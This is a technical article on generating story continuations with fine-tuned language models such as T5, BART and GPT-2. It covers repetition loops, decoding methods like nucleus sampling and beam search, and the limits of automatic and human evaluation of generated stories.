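| T5 Base | 47 → 260 | 0.907 → 0.984 | 0.993 → 0.654 |
| GPT-2 Small | 224 → 268 | 0.920 → 0.956 | 0.985 → 0.991 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 228 → 250 | 0.935 → 0.961 | 0.986 → 0.960 |
| GPT-Neo Small | 244 → 280 | 0.947 → 0.978 | 0.919 → 0.934 |
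| Human text | 466 | 0.990 | 0.817 |

Fine-tuning clearly stopped T5 from ending its stories after a sentence or two. T5 Base also wrote 249 words on average for WritingPrompts, although it had trained only on the old books. But the new lengths probably reflect the 350-token limit Debets set for every story, since 260 English words are roughly 350 tokens. When Debets later lowered the limit to 200 tokens, stories averaged about 150 words. The longer stories therefore don't show that T5 had learned to end a story.

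### Good grammar scores for bad stories

T5 Small had the same grammar score as T5 Base, and on WritingPrompts its score matched that of human text, at 0.987. But its stories were the most repetitive of the five. In a sample about a farmer, the model wrote "The farmer said, 'I will go and see you'" again and again. Across all 300 fairy-tale prompts, its trigram diversity was 0.08, compared with 0.82 for human text.

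A grammar checker can't catch repetition, because a repeated sentence can still be grammatical. It also misses nonsense made of real words: GPT-Neo Small scored 0.978, though its prose was often impossible to follow. Debets concluded that such measures can be used to find models that might write decent stories, but not to choose the best one.

The grammar score also led Debets to a poor version of T5 Small. Debets fine-tuned each model for up to 150 epochs (passes through the training data) and reported the version with the best grammar. For T5 Small that was the version after only five epochs, which was the most repetitive:

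| Epochs | T5 Small, grammar | T5 Small, trigram diversity | T5 Base, trigram diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.984 | 0.082 | 0.080 |
| 22 | 0.977 | 0.115 | 0.225 |
| 50 | 0.975 | 0.165 | 0.468 |
| 100 | 0.967 | 0.243 | 0.641 |
| 150 | 0.972 | 0.339 | 0.666 |

After five epochs, T5 Base was as repetitive as T5 Small. It became less repetitive than T5 Small only with much more training, so part of the difference in the main results comes from comparing T5 Small after 5 epochs with T5 Base after 125. Still, T5 Small was more repetitive at every later stage.

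A model trained for a long time on a small dataset can memorise passages. *Christmas Every Day and Other Stories* appears twice in Debets's list of source books, so the same passages could have ended up in both training and test data. T5 Base's most readable sample, about a prize pumpkin, seems to follow a story in that book almost word for word. Anyone fine-tuning on books should remove duplicates, reserve whole books for testing, and search the training data for phrases from any sample that looks surprisingly good.

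### How a loop feeds itself

T5 Small's passage about the farmer is an example of a repetition loop. Once "I will go and see you" is in $y_{<t}$, the output so far, the model has a pattern to copy. Copying it adds a second instance, which makes a third more likely.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured this effect in *Learning to Break the Loop*. They took 1,000 sentences from books, 1,000 from Wikipedia and 1,000 strings of random tokens, and repeated each one 100 times. They fed these sequences to a decoder-only model with 750 million parameters and recorded the probability it gave to each token at each repetition. In their example, this means comparing the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love".

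A single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of the tokens. Further copies raised the probability more, until it levelled off. This happened even with the random strings, but more strongly with sentences to which the model initially gave a high probability.

A small rise per token makes a big difference to a whole sentence. Suppose a sentence has ten tokens, and the probability of copying each one rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and then 0.99. The probability of copying the entire sentence is then

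$$0.5^{10} \approx 0.001, \qquad 0.9^{10} \approx 0.35, \qquad 0.99^{10} \approx 0.90.$$

Human writing contains few examples of how to get out of such a loop. In the Wikipedia articles that Xu and colleagues used for training, only about 0.02% of sentences repeated the one before. Teacher forcing puts human text in $y_{<t}$, so during training a model almost never has to predict what follows three copies of the same sentence. T5 Small's farmer sample breaks out of its loop once, when the farmer offers his pumpkins, but the old sentence returns a few lines later, with the earlier copies still in the decoder's context.

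The measurements come from a model that differs from T5 in architecture and training data, so the exact figures may not apply to T5. The mechanism probably does, since T5's decoder also predicts each token from its own earlier output. Xu and colleagues mention BART as another model that gets stuck in this way.

They also proposed a remedy, called DITTO, that changes the training. Software repeats a training sentence until it fills the model's context, and the model learns to give each copy a lower probability than the one before. For a token at position $l$ of copy $n$, the loss is

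$$-\log\left(1 - \left|\,p_{n,l} - \lambda\, p_{n-1,l}\,\right|\right).$$

$p_{n,l}$ is the token's probability in the current copy, and $p_{n-1,l}$ is its probability in the previous one, which training treats as fixed. If $\lambda$ is 0.5 and the previous probability was 0.6, the loss is lowest when the current probability is 0.3. Half of the training updates use these artificial loops and half use ordinary text. DITTO reduced repetition without making the model worse at predicting human text. However, it requires further training, whereas the decoding methods below can be changed at any time.

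### Five ways to pick the next word

Suppose a model has read the story about the boat and started its continuation with "She". In this invented example, it gives the next token these probabilities: "believed" 0.40, "asked" 0.25, "laughed" 0.15, "knew" 0.10, "wept" 0.06, "sank" 0.03 and "Tuesday" 0.01. The last two would probably ruin the sentence.

**Greedy decoding** always takes the most probable token, here "believed". It then runs the model on "She believed" and again takes the most probable token. The same opening always gives the same continuation. Because each token is likely, greedy decoding tends to produce high-probability sentences, which Xu and colleagues found most prone to repetition.

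**Beam search** keeps several partial texts at once. With a beam size of 2, it first keeps "She believed" (0.40) and "She asked" (0.25). Suppose "him" has a probability of 0.50 after "believed", and "where" has 0.90 after "asked". Then

$$p(\text{believed him}) = 0.40 \times 0.50 = 0.200, \qquad p(\text{asked where}) = 0.25 \times 0.90 = 0.225.$$

If these are the two best extensions, beam search keeps both, and "She asked where" is now the more probable. Greedy decoding would have missed it. Beam search is better at finding probable text, which is useful in translation, but in a story the most probable text is often dull or repetitive.

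**Temperature sampling** adjusts how even the probabilities are, then uses them to pick a token at random. It raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$, where $\tau$ is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability before rescaling, so "believed" rises from 0.40 to 0.62 and "sank" falls from 0.03 to 0.003. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even.

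**Top-k sampling** keeps the $k$ most probable tokens and draws from those. With $k = 3$, only "believed", "asked" and "laughed" remain. Their probabilities add up to 0.80, so each is divided by 0.80.

**Nucleus sampling**, or top-p sampling, adds up the token probabilities from highest to lowest until the total reaches a chosen value $p$, and keeps only the tokens it has counted. With $p = 0.95$, the running total is 0.40, 0.65, 0.80, 0.90 and then 0.96, so it keeps five tokens.

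| Next token | Model's probability | Greedy | Temperature 0.5 | Top-k, k = 3 | Nucleus, p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| believed | 0.40 | 1 | 0.616 | 0.500 | 0.417 |
| asked | 0.25 | 0 | 0.241 | 0.313 | 0.260 |
| laughed | 0.15 | 0 | 0.087 | 0.188 | 0.156 |
| knew | 0.10 | 0 | 0.039 | 0 | 0.104 |
| wept | 0.06 | 0 | 0.014 | 0 | 0.063 |
| sank | 0.03 | 0 | 0.003 | 0 | 0 |
| Tuesday | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0004 | 0 | 0 |

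Removing unlikely tokens matters more as a text gets longer. If each step had a 4% chance of producing a bad token, a 350-token continuation would contain about 14.

Nucleus sampling keeps fewer candidate tokens when the model's probability is concentrated on a few of them, whereas top-k sampling always keeps the same number. After "He told our", the model might give "mother" a probability of 0.97. Nucleus sampling with $p = 0.95$ then keeps only "mother", but top-k with $k = 50$ also keeps 49 other tokens. Where hundreds of tokens would fit, top-k still keeps only 50.

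This may explain why T5 Small looped in Debets's results even with sampling, which used $k = 50$ and $p = 0.95$ together. Once a loop has pushed the next token's probability above 0.95, the nucleus contains only that token, and sampling gives the same result as greedy decoding. Sampling mainly helps by making a loop less likely to start.

For continuations, the evidence generally favours cutting off the least likely tokens. *SOL* (2026) compared nucleus sampling at $p = 0.95$ with unrestricted sampling from GPT-2 XL, using two measures of how closely a set of generated texts resembles human web text. Nucleus sampling was better on both measures when the model continued a prompt, but unrestricted sampling was better when it wrote without one.

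Newer models still repeat themselves when the decoding method is unsuitable. In *GUARD*, Ding, Garces Arias and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-7B, a decoder-only model with 7 billion parameters, continue 1,947 passages from books for up to 256 tokens. Human text scored 95 for diversity, while greedy decoding scored 4 and beam search 5. Top-k sampling with $k = 50$ scored 92, and nucleus sampling with $p = 0.95$ scored 89. Greedy decoding and beam search also scored higher than human text for coherence, so repetition raises that score, much as it raised Debets's grammar score.

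Ding and colleagues developed a method that adapts to the model's uncertainty and makes a token less likely each time it appears. With GPT-4 as judge, the method's continuations beat those from nucleus sampling in 49% of cases and lost in 34%. They tested only pretrained decoder-only models, so the result is weak evidence about a fine-tuned T5.

Nucleus sampling with $p = 0.95$ or top-k sampling with $k = 50$ is a sensible starting point for a story model. *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) used both values because they had done best in earlier tests. The best setting varies with the model and the kind of text, so these values are worth checking on a few dozen prompts. Decoding can also affect how often a model writes offensive text.

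### Larger beams and choosing among finished stories

In machine translation, a larger beam improves the output up to a point and then makes it worse. Debets tested whether the same was true of stories, using a T5 Base model fine-tuned on fairy tales and fantasy. The experiment combined beam search with sampling, which extends each beam with randomly drawn tokens, so a beam size of 1 meant sampling alone. For each prompt, the model wrote ten candidates of up to 200 tokens, and a scoring program picked one.

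| Beam size | Trigram diversity | Grammar | Word overlap with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.829 | 0.979 | 0.318 |
| 5 | 0.646 | 0.967 | 0.385 |
| 10 | 0.598 | 0.964 | 0.389 |
| 20 | 0.548 | 0.957 | 0.399 |
| 30 | 0.531 | 0.955 | 0.400 |

Unlike in translation, no beam size above 1 helped. Most of the diversity was lost between beam sizes 1 and 5, and the stories also reused more words from the prompt. A second scoring program showed much the same pattern, with trigram diversity falling from 0.845 to 0.512. Debets did not ask people to rate these stories, but the automatic results give no reason to add beams to a sampler.

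Choosing among finished stories worked better. The scoring program in the table combined readability, positive sentiment, variety of words, common fairy-tale vocabulary, similarity between sentences, and distance from the original model's predictions. With a limit of 350 tokens, T5 Base had a trigram diversity of 0.563 without selection and 0.781 when the program picked the best of ten complete stories, compared with 0.787 for human text. But when the program picked the best short passage at every stage for the model to continue, diversity fell to 0.373. Debets suggested that this has the same weakness as greedy decoding, in that a promising passage can lead to a poor story.

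Debets also trained a classifier to tell generated stories from human ones. It was right 87% of the time without selection and 67% of the time when the best of ten stories was used. Accuracy fell to 61% when another classifier of the same kind selected the stories, partly because this method favoured stories that such classifiers label as human. Still, generating ten stories and keeping one is a simple improvement when enough computing power is available, and a human reader can choose which to keep.

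In another experiment, Debets fine-tuned the same T5 Base for ten more epochs on the original data plus stories the model had generated. Trigram diversity rose from 0.563 to 0.741 without any selection, and the classifier's accuracy fell to 75%. The stories still strayed from the plot at times.

### Blocking repetition and forcing length

Most software for running these models also has settings that directly control repetition and length. They are easy to switch on, but each can damage a story in a different way.

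**Repeated-phrase blocking** forbids any sequence of $n$ tokens from appearing twice. With $n = 3$, if the continuation already contains "sold the boat" and the model has just written "sold the" again, the probability of "boat" becomes zero, so the model has to choose another word, such as "car", which may contradict the story. Xu and colleagues point out that blocking also penalises necessary repetition, such as names and set phrases. A surname split into three tokens could appear only once. Blocking also doesn't stop loops whose wording changes slightly each time.

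In *TextBox 2.0*, a software library for text generation, Tang, Li and colleagues (2022) used n-gram blocking with $n = 3$ and a beam size of 5 for BART-large on ROCStories. Their Distinct-4, the percentage of four-word sequences that are distinct, was 78.8, compared with 69.9 in earlier work. They thought their better results in general might come from changes in training, so the gain may not be due to blocking. Blocking has few chances to do harm in five-sentence stories, but in a 700-word story, $n = 4$ or $5$ would be safer than $3$.

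**A repetition penalty** lowers the score of every token that has already appeared. A model first gives each token a score $s$, which can be positive or negative, and then converts the scores into probabilities. The usual penalty, with strength $\theta$, is

$$s' = \begin{cases} s/\theta & \text{if } s > 0 \\ s \cdot \theta & \text{if } s < 0 \end{cases}$$

Debets used $\theta = 1.5$ for all five models. Suppose "boat" has appeared before and scores 3, while "car" is new and scores 2. Without a penalty, "boat" has a probability of 0.73 and "car" 0.27. The penalty divides the score of "boat" by 1.5, which lowers it to 2 and makes the two words equally likely.

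If the scores are instead −27 and −28, the probabilities before the penalty don't change, because they depend only on the difference between the scores. But the penalty changes −27 to −40.5, which lowers the probability of "boat" to about 4 in a million. The same setting can have a mild effect in one model and almost ban a word in another.

If Debets used the usual formula, this could explain why T5 Small still looped while the GPT models hardly ever repeated a phrase. GPT-2 Small's trigram diversity was 0.985 before fine-tuning and 0.991 after, well above the 0.817 of human text, and its prose was hard to follow. Text soon stops making sense if it can't reuse "the", "he" or a comma. Debets concluded that the GPT models did worse than T5 Base, but the penalty may be partly responsible. Running the same models with $\theta = 1$, which switches the penalty off, would show whether it is.

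**A minimum length** forbids the token that ends the text until the story has reached a certain size. It is tempting with T5, which often stops too soon. Suppose the model gives the end token a probability of 0.85 and "He" 0.06. With the end token forbidden, the probability of "He" becomes

$$\frac{0.06}{1 - 0.85} = 0.40.$$

If a minimum length prevents the model from ending a story that is more or less over, the model continues from a word it had given a low probability. It may then repeat itself or bring in an unrelated event. A minimum length also can't make up for a lack of fine-tuning. The T5 models that copied their prompts had not been fine-tuned, and a minimum length would probably just have made them copy more. Fine-tuning on stories of the desired length is a better solution.

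### The limits of diversity scores

Debets's thesis doesn't show how T5 compares with BART. Tang and colleagues reported a Distinct-4 of 78.8 for BART, but that score isn't comparable with Debets's results, because Debets used different stories, different decoding and three-word sequences instead of four. A fair comparison would require fine-tuning both models on the same stories and picking words the same way.

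Even then, a higher Distinct-4 would not necessarily mean a better story. Shuffling the words of a good story would raise its score, and Debets's GPT models produced prose that was varied but bad. The measure also doesn't take the opening into account, so leaving out the brother and the boat does not lower a continuation's score.

A repetition count that covers all the stories together doesn't distinguish loops within a story from phrases shared between stories. In the ROCStories result from *TextBox 2.0*, blocking repeated three-token sequences also ruled out repeated four-word sequences within a story, yet 21% of the four-word sequences were still repeats. Nearly all of them must have come from phrases shared between stories, such as a common way to begin or end. Debets's trigram diversity has the same weakness, so T5 Small's 0.08 could come partly from sentences shared between stories.

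## Comparing continuations side by side

Diversity and grammar scores aren't enough to choose between a fine-tuned T5, a fine-tuned BART and a newer model, so someone has to read the continuations each model writes for the same openings. This comparison can easily mislead if the reader sees only a few samples or knows which model wrote them.

### Setting up the comparison

1. Choose the openings before seeing any output, from stories that none of the models saw in fine-tuning.
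2. Give every model the same openings, length limit and decoding settings. Comparing T5 with beam search to BART with nucleus sampling is mostly a test of decoding.
3. Generate several continuations of each opening and keep them all.
4. Add the human continuation, cut at the end of a sentence to about the same length as the others.
5. Replace the models' names with letters, and shuffle the order again for every opening.
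6. Record all judgements before looking up which letter was which.

*Locally Typical Sampling* (2022), a paper on decoding, followed a similar procedure. Raters first read the criteria, with examples of stories that met or failed them. They then saw a prompt followed by several stories, one written by a person and the others generated with different decoding methods, in random order, and scored each story from 1 to 5. Every task contained an attention check, and the team threw out responses from anyone who failed it.

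Hiding the names matters because labels saying who wrote a text change people's choices. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, took 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one anecdote in many styles, and had GPT-4 write a version of each. They asked 556 people which version better matched the intended style. People chose GPT-4's version 55.3% of the time without labels, 47.8% with correct labels and 61.5% with swapped labels. Labels affected thirteen language models more when they were given the same task. The models chose GPT-4's version 49.4% of the time without labels, 29.8% with correct labels and 64.1% with swapped labels. An automatic judge should therefore not see the names either.

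Keeping every sample prevents a weak model from looking good through selection. Suppose one model writes a good continuation 20% of the time and another 10% of the time. If somebody shows only the best of ten from each, the chance that it is good is

$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65.$$

Both models now look usable, and the first no longer looks twice as good as the second. If the finished system will pick the best of ten continuations, as in one of Debets's experiments, the comparison should also use the best of ten for every model, chosen by the same method.

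### How many continuations to read

If a model fails in a fraction $f$ of its outputs, the chance that $n$ independent samples contain no failure is $(1-f)^n$. If it fails in 5% of outputs, someone who reads ten continuations has a $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$ chance of seeing no failure, and someone who reads sixty has a $0.95^{60} \approx 0.05$ chance.

| Share of outputs with the failure | Chance of missing it in 10 samples | In 20 samples | In 60 samples | In 300 samples |
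|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 1% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 5% | 60% | 36% | 5% | almost 0 |
| 1% | 90% | 82% | 55% | 5% |

As a rule of thumb, if $n$ samples contain no failure, the true failure rate is probably below $3/n$. Sixty clean samples are compatible with a rate of up to about 5%, and ten clean samples with up to about 30% (26% by the exact formula). Either sample could easily miss an insult that appears in one story out of a hundred.

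These figures assume that the samples are independent, and continuations of the same opening usually aren't. An opening about an obscure character may cause trouble every time, while one about a lost dog may never do so. A standard approximation for the number of independent samples to which $n$ samples are equivalent is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho},$$

where $m$ is the number of samples per opening and $\rho$ measures how alike they are, from 0 to 1. With $\rho = 0.3$, sixty samples from 20 openings (three each) count as about 38. Sixty samples from three openings (20 each) count as only 9. It is therefore better to add openings than to generate more continuations of the same few. Three samples per opening are usually enough to see whether a bad result was bad luck.

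### BART, GPT-3 and human writers

*The Next Chapter*, by Xie, Cohn and Lau (2023), has the fullest comparison involving one of these models. They compared a fine-tuned BART-large, with about 400 million parameters, to GPT-3, with 175 billion, and to human writers. They also included HINT and ProGen, which add story-specific training or planning to BART, and two systems based mainly on GPT-2. GPT-3 received two or three example stories in its prompt and no fine-tuning. All the models used nucleus sampling with $p = 0.95$.

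Xie, Cohn and Lau used three datasets. For ROCStories, the models received the first sentence and wrote the other four. For WritingPrompts, they received only the premise and wrote about ten sentences. For CNN news articles, they wrote from a headline-like opening. The researchers randomly chose 20 prompts from each dataset, took one story per writer for each prompt, and had three crowdworkers score every story from 1 to 5 on five scales.

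To be hired, workers had to complete a trial task in which they rated a human story at least 3.5 and a story from a crude three-word model at most 2.0. Only 10 out of 100 passed. The team then repeated the study with 15 volunteers from their university, 14 of them PhD students, using 20 new prompts per dataset.

These are the WritingPrompts scores, with the crowdworkers' average first and the volunteers' second:

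| Writer | Fluency | Coherence | Relatedness to the prompt | Logic | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 3.42 / 3.45 | 2.73 / 2.77 | 2.08 / 2.08 | 2.27 / 2.38 | 1.87 / 2.30 |
| HINT | 3.32 / 3.60 | 2.63 / 2.72 | 2.02 / 2.07 | 2.25 / 2.68 | 1.77 / 2.08 |
| ProGen | 3.45 / 3.55 | 3.08 / 3.03 | 2.35 / 2.23 | 2.57 / 2.57 | 1.98 / 2.45 |
| GPT-3 | 4.37 / 4.57 | 4.67 / 4.65 | 4.28 / 4.08 | 4.48 / 4.22 | 3.47 / 3.82 |
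| Human | 4.13 / 4.05 | 4.22 / 4.07 | 3.05 / 3.73 | 3.75 / 3.87 | 2.97 / 3.78 |

Under the raters' instructions, a fluency score of 3 meant a few grammar errors that did little to hinder understanding. A coherence score of 3 meant that many parts were irrelevant or contradictory but the reader could still follow the story, and a 2 meant that most sentences were irrelevant or contradictory and the story was hard to understand. A relatedness score of 2 meant a weak connection with the prompt, and a logic score of 2 meant that the story was mostly absurd. BART's average story was therefore readable sentence by sentence, but hard to follow as a whole and only weakly connected to its premise.

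BART did better on ROCStories, where crowdworkers gave it 3.92 for fluency, 3.38 for coherence, 3.48 for relatedness and 3.03 for logic, compared with 4.22, 4.58, 4.42 and 4.48 for human stories. The stories in ROCStories are shorter and simpler, and the prompt was the story's actual first sentence, so it's unclear from the scores which of these differences helped BART.

BART's WritingPrompts scores hardly changed between the two groups of raters, apart from interest, but the human stories' relatedness score rose from 3.05 to 3.73 and their interest score from 2.97 to 3.78. Both the raters and the prompts had changed, so either could be the reason. Averages over 20 prompts can shift this much.

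#### What the comparison can't separate

GPT-3 was more than 400 times as large as BART, and the team adapted it to stories differently, so its lead is not evidence that an encoder-decoder design is worse for fiction.

GPT-3's apparent win over human writers is also doubtful. Xie and colleagues cut the WritingPrompts stories to their first ten sentences, so raters compared the start of a longer human story with a complete short one from GPT-3. In one premise, the reader meets a frightened Grim Reaper at a crossroads. The human excerpt begins with a walk along a snowy road and stops before the Reaper arrives, and raters gave it 1.67 for relatedness. GPT-3's story introduces the Reaper in its first sentence and scored 4.67.

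Length probably mattered less on WritingPrompts, where GPT-3 averaged 121 words, BART 129 and the human excerpts 150. On the news articles, GPT-3 averaged 147 words, BART 374 and people 499. Xie and colleagues suggested that GPT-3's articles may have scored well partly because they were easier to read. They checked ten of these articles by hand and found that seven retold actual news stories. They found only one such case among ten WritingPrompts stories.

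The human writers scored about 1.5 points higher than BART for both coherence and logic, and none of this explains that gap. BART's stories were almost as long as the human excerpts, and the cut put the human writers at a disadvantage. The gap is the most useful result here for someone considering BART. The comparison with GPT-3 is mainly of historical interest, since much stronger models have replaced GPT-3.

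### Four stories about a phone call

Xie and colleagues printed the four models' stories together for the WritingPrompts premise "cthulhu calls your cell, he needs to be picked up". The premise is a joke because Cthulhu is a monstrous god from horror fiction.

In GPT-3's continuation, the narrator answers the phone respectfully. Cthulhu asks for a lift from the airport, says he will land in about an hour, and promises to text the flight number. The narrator gets ready and reflects that Cthulhu is demanding but a pleasure to serve. Every line follows from the one before, the story stays in the second person like the premise, and the deadpan tone suits the joke. A critic might complain that nothing goes wrong and that the ending is flat.

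BART's story opens in an office, where the narrator says something about a phone call and confuses some coworkers. Somebody has to "pick up on your cravings". The story then lists strange names, including "payliver", and mentions "four people's fault" and "the fifth", without making clear what "the fifth" refers to. Three girls are suddenly screaming in the street while a family of four picks one of them up. "The two men" then approach, although the story has not introduced them. Cthulhu never appears, and the story repeats the words "phone call" and "pick up" from the premise but omits the request that connected them.

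HINT's story is easier to read, but its dialogue makes no progress, even though each sentence could belong to a real conversation. A technician wants his cell phone back, and he and another man keep discussing whether anyone has time to pick it up. The phrase "the technician said" occurs three times in a short passage. In the premise, "picked up" meant giving somebody a lift, but here it means lifting an object. Cthulhu is again missing from the story.

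ProGen's story does include Cthulhu, though it misspells his name as "ctlulhu". It begins with someone missing a child, then moves to a mother and a bathtub, and several unidentified people shout. The narrator insists twice that "it's never like this". The phone call that should have started the story comes only in the last line, when the phone rings and Cthulhu's voice booms out, so the frantic tone before it has no apparent cause.

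| Writer | Does Cthulhu phone? | Does anyone need a lift? | What a reader is likely to notice first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Yes, at the start | Yes | A coherent scene with little conflict |
| BART | No | No | People and events that appear without explanation |
| HINT | No | No | The same exchange going round in circles |
| ProGen | Yes, at the end | No | Unidentified speakers and a misplaced phone call |

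Comparing stories from different prompts can reveal patterns that a single story doesn't. BART's Cthulhu story includes a "cilia de los angeles". Given a premise calling for a story that makes the reader sympathise with a member of ISIS, BART wrote about a girl named "isis de los angeles". The same unusual surname in two unrelated stories suggests a pattern learned in training, though it could be a coincidence. HINT's loops also recur across prompts. Given a premise about Hitler waking up in the afterlife, it ended the story by repeating his name.

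Xie and colleagues presented the Cthulhu stories to illustrate GPT-3's advantage when a premise requires unusual knowledge, so the stories are not a random sample. They show what failures look like, but the average scores are better evidence of how common failures were.

With newer models, side-by-side reading often reveals subtler differences. In *Steering Readerly Dynamics*, Li, Kapadia and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5-27B, a decoder-only model, an opening from a stand-up routine about school maths. The human comedian set up a joke in the next passage and delivered it in the one after. The model delivered a punchline in both, as the team found it usually did. Its sentences made sense but the pacing was weak, which would be hard to see without the human version next to it.

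### When word overlap ranks the worst story first

Xie and colleagues also scored the stories automatically. One of their measures was *corpus BLEU*, which checks how many of a story's short word sequences, up to four words long, also occur in human stories. They compared each story with all the human stories in the test set. These are the WritingPrompts results, with the crowdworkers' coherence scores in the last column:

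| Writer | Corpus BLEU (higher is better) | BERTScore (higher is better) | BARTScore (lower is better) | Distinct three-word sequences | Readers' coherence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HINT | 45.5 | 80.8 | 4.1 | 33.9% | 2.63 |
| BART | 32.6 | 81.4 | 5.4 | 77.5% | 2.73 |
| ProGen | 32.3 | 81.4 | 5.4 | 77.2% | 3.08 |
| GPT-3 | 28.6 | 81.6 | 4.3 | 69.6% | 4.67 |
| Human | – | – | 5.7 | 83.7% | 4.22 |

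Corpus BLEU ranked the four models in exactly the opposite order to the crowdworkers. HINT came first by a wide margin, although the crowdworkers ranked it last on all five scales. This is probably because HINT kept using very common phrases. A phrase like "I'm just going to" will occur somewhere in a thousand human stories, whatever they are about, so it counts as a match, while a specific detail such as Cthulhu's flight number probably matches nothing.

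Other automatic measures use a language model. BERTScore compares the meanings of words in context. It ranked GPT-3 first and HINT last, but only 0.8 points separated them. BARTScore measures the probability BART assigns to a story given its premise. Xie and colleagues considered such model-based measures more reliable than word overlap, but on WritingPrompts, BARTScore rated HINT best and the human stories worst. The loops in HINT's stories probably raised their scores, while the less predictable word choices in the human stories lowered theirs.

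Xie, Li and colleagues (2023), in *DELTASCORE*, used the same human ratings to test a possible correction. Their method damages a story $s$ to produce a worse version $s'$, then measures how much less probable a language model finds the damaged version, given the premise $c$:

$$\text{DeltaScore}(s) = \log p(s \mid c) - \log p(s' \mid c)$$

Each term is an average per token. Damage lowers the score of an incoherent story less than that of a coherent one. For example, shuffling the words might take a coherent story from −2.0 to −5.0, a difference of 3.0, and an incoherent story from −3.5 to −5.0, a difference of 1.5. Shuffling all the words worked surprisingly well for several aspects of quality, perhaps because it corrects for the length of a story and for how common its words are. The test left out human-written stories because they would have favoured measures that compare a text with a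 human reference. It therefore can't show whether DeltaScore avoids BARTScore's tendency to give human writing low scores.

The problem with automatic measures remains. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, compared seven such measures with people's ratings of 200 stories. Most correlations were between −0.2 and 0.2, where 0 means no relationship.

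### How a human story changes the ratings

Human ratings also have problems. *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) used 200 WritingPrompts premises, each with one human story and one by a fine-tuned GPT-2, all cut to at most 150 words. Crowdworkers scored the stories from 1 to 5. Some saw only human stories, others saw only GPT-2's, and a third group saw both for the same premise. Three English teachers also rated all the human stories, then all of GPT-2's a week later.

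| Raters and what they saw | Coherence, human | Coherence, GPT-2 | Relevance, human | Relevance, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers, one kind of story | 3.92 to 4.11 | 3.82 | 3.46 to 3.71 | 3.44 |
| Crowdworkers, both side by side | 3.83 | 3.39 | 3.49 | 2.70 |
| Teachers, one kind at a time | 4.38 | 3.73 | 3.82 | 2.54 |

The ranges in the first row come from running the same task with human stories on three different days. On the day the human stories scored lowest for coherence, they were only 0.10 ahead of GPT-2's, but the gap was 0.44 when workers rated the two side by side. For relevance, nearly all of the change came from GPT-2's score, which dropped from 3.44 to 2.70 once workers could see what a relevant story looked like.

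Karpinska and colleagues thought that workers rate more generously when they see only incoherent stories. If T5 and BART both write badly and are compared without human stories, a score of 3.8 may only mean that a story was better than the previous one. The teachers could tell human stories from model-written ones without seeing them together, but said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on a standard. They thought a side-by-side layout would have been easier.

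Grammar scores were almost the same for both kinds of story in every comparison, and the teachers rated GPT-2 slightly higher, 4.56 to 4.50. Grammar has since become even less useful for comparing stories. *Constrained Semantic Decompression in LLMs through Persian Proverb-Conditioned Story Generation* (2026) reports that raters agreed less about fluency than about other qualities, because modern models rarely make explicit grammatical errors.

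Careless reading is another problem. Karpinska and colleagues lost an average of 42% of their ratings after removing workers who typically spent under 40 seconds on a task. Even attentive readers may focus on the wrong things. *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021) found that untrained raters concentrated on surface fluency, and recommended training them with examples. Teachers don't cost much more than crowdworkers, at about $188 compared with $144 for 200 stories.

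Experienced readers also disagree, but they can often resolve their disagreements. Two of the teachers met to discuss the 60 ratings on which they differed most. When they scored the stories again, one of them gave a different score than before in about 20% of cases. After discussion, they agreed on 80% of the stories and differed on the rest because they were not equally strict.

### Scores or choices?

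Readers can either score each continuation or say which of two they prefer. Scores show how far apart two continuations are, but averaging them assumes that the step from 1 to 2 equals the step from 4 to 5. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) note in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* that this assumption is usually left unstated. Averages can also hide a preference. If three readers give continuation A scores of 5, 5 and 1 and continuation B scores of 4, 4 and 3, both average 3.67, although two of the three readers preferred A.

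Choosing between continuations avoids this and needs no shared standard, but it isn't always more reliable. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) had people both rank and score summaries. Ranking was more reliable than scoring for coherence but not for repetition, possibly because readers could not declare a tie between summaries that were about equally repetitive. It makes sense to allow ties, and to count repetitions instead of asking readers for an opinion about them.

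A small number of choices can mislead as easily as a small number of samples. Suppose readers prefer BART's continuation for 14 of 20 openings and T5's for the other six. If the models were equally good, BART would still win at least 14 times with a probability of

$$\sum_{k=14}^{20} \binom{20}{k} \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{20} \approx 0.058.$$

That is about one time in 17, so the result is suggestive at best. If BART won 42 of 60, the same 70%, the probability would be about 0.001.

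Pairwise preferences with ties are the simpler way to choose between a few models, and scores for coherence and relatedness can show whether the winner is good enough. Neither method identifies what went wrong, so readers should also mark the passages that bothered them and name the type of error.

### Language models as judges

Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers increasingly use language models to score stories. Li and colleagues did this because their human raters disagreed so much that a direct comparison would have required too many ratings. They first checked the model's scores against those of ten people. When two passages differed by less than 10 points on the model's 100-point scale, it was hard to tell whether people saw any difference.

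*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tested language models as judges on 2,480 pairs of human-written stories from the Reddit forum behind WritingPrompts. The story with clearly more upvotes counted as the better one. Guessing would pick it 50% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best general-purpose model tested, picked it 73% of the time, and smaller open models 56–60%. Models that the team trained on other pairs from the forum reached 78%.

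They controlled for two common biases. The more popular story was the longer one in 65% of the original pairs, so they balanced the lengths. A judge trained without this step strongly favoured the longer story in most cases. They also showed the general-purpose judges each pair in both orders, because such models often favour one position.

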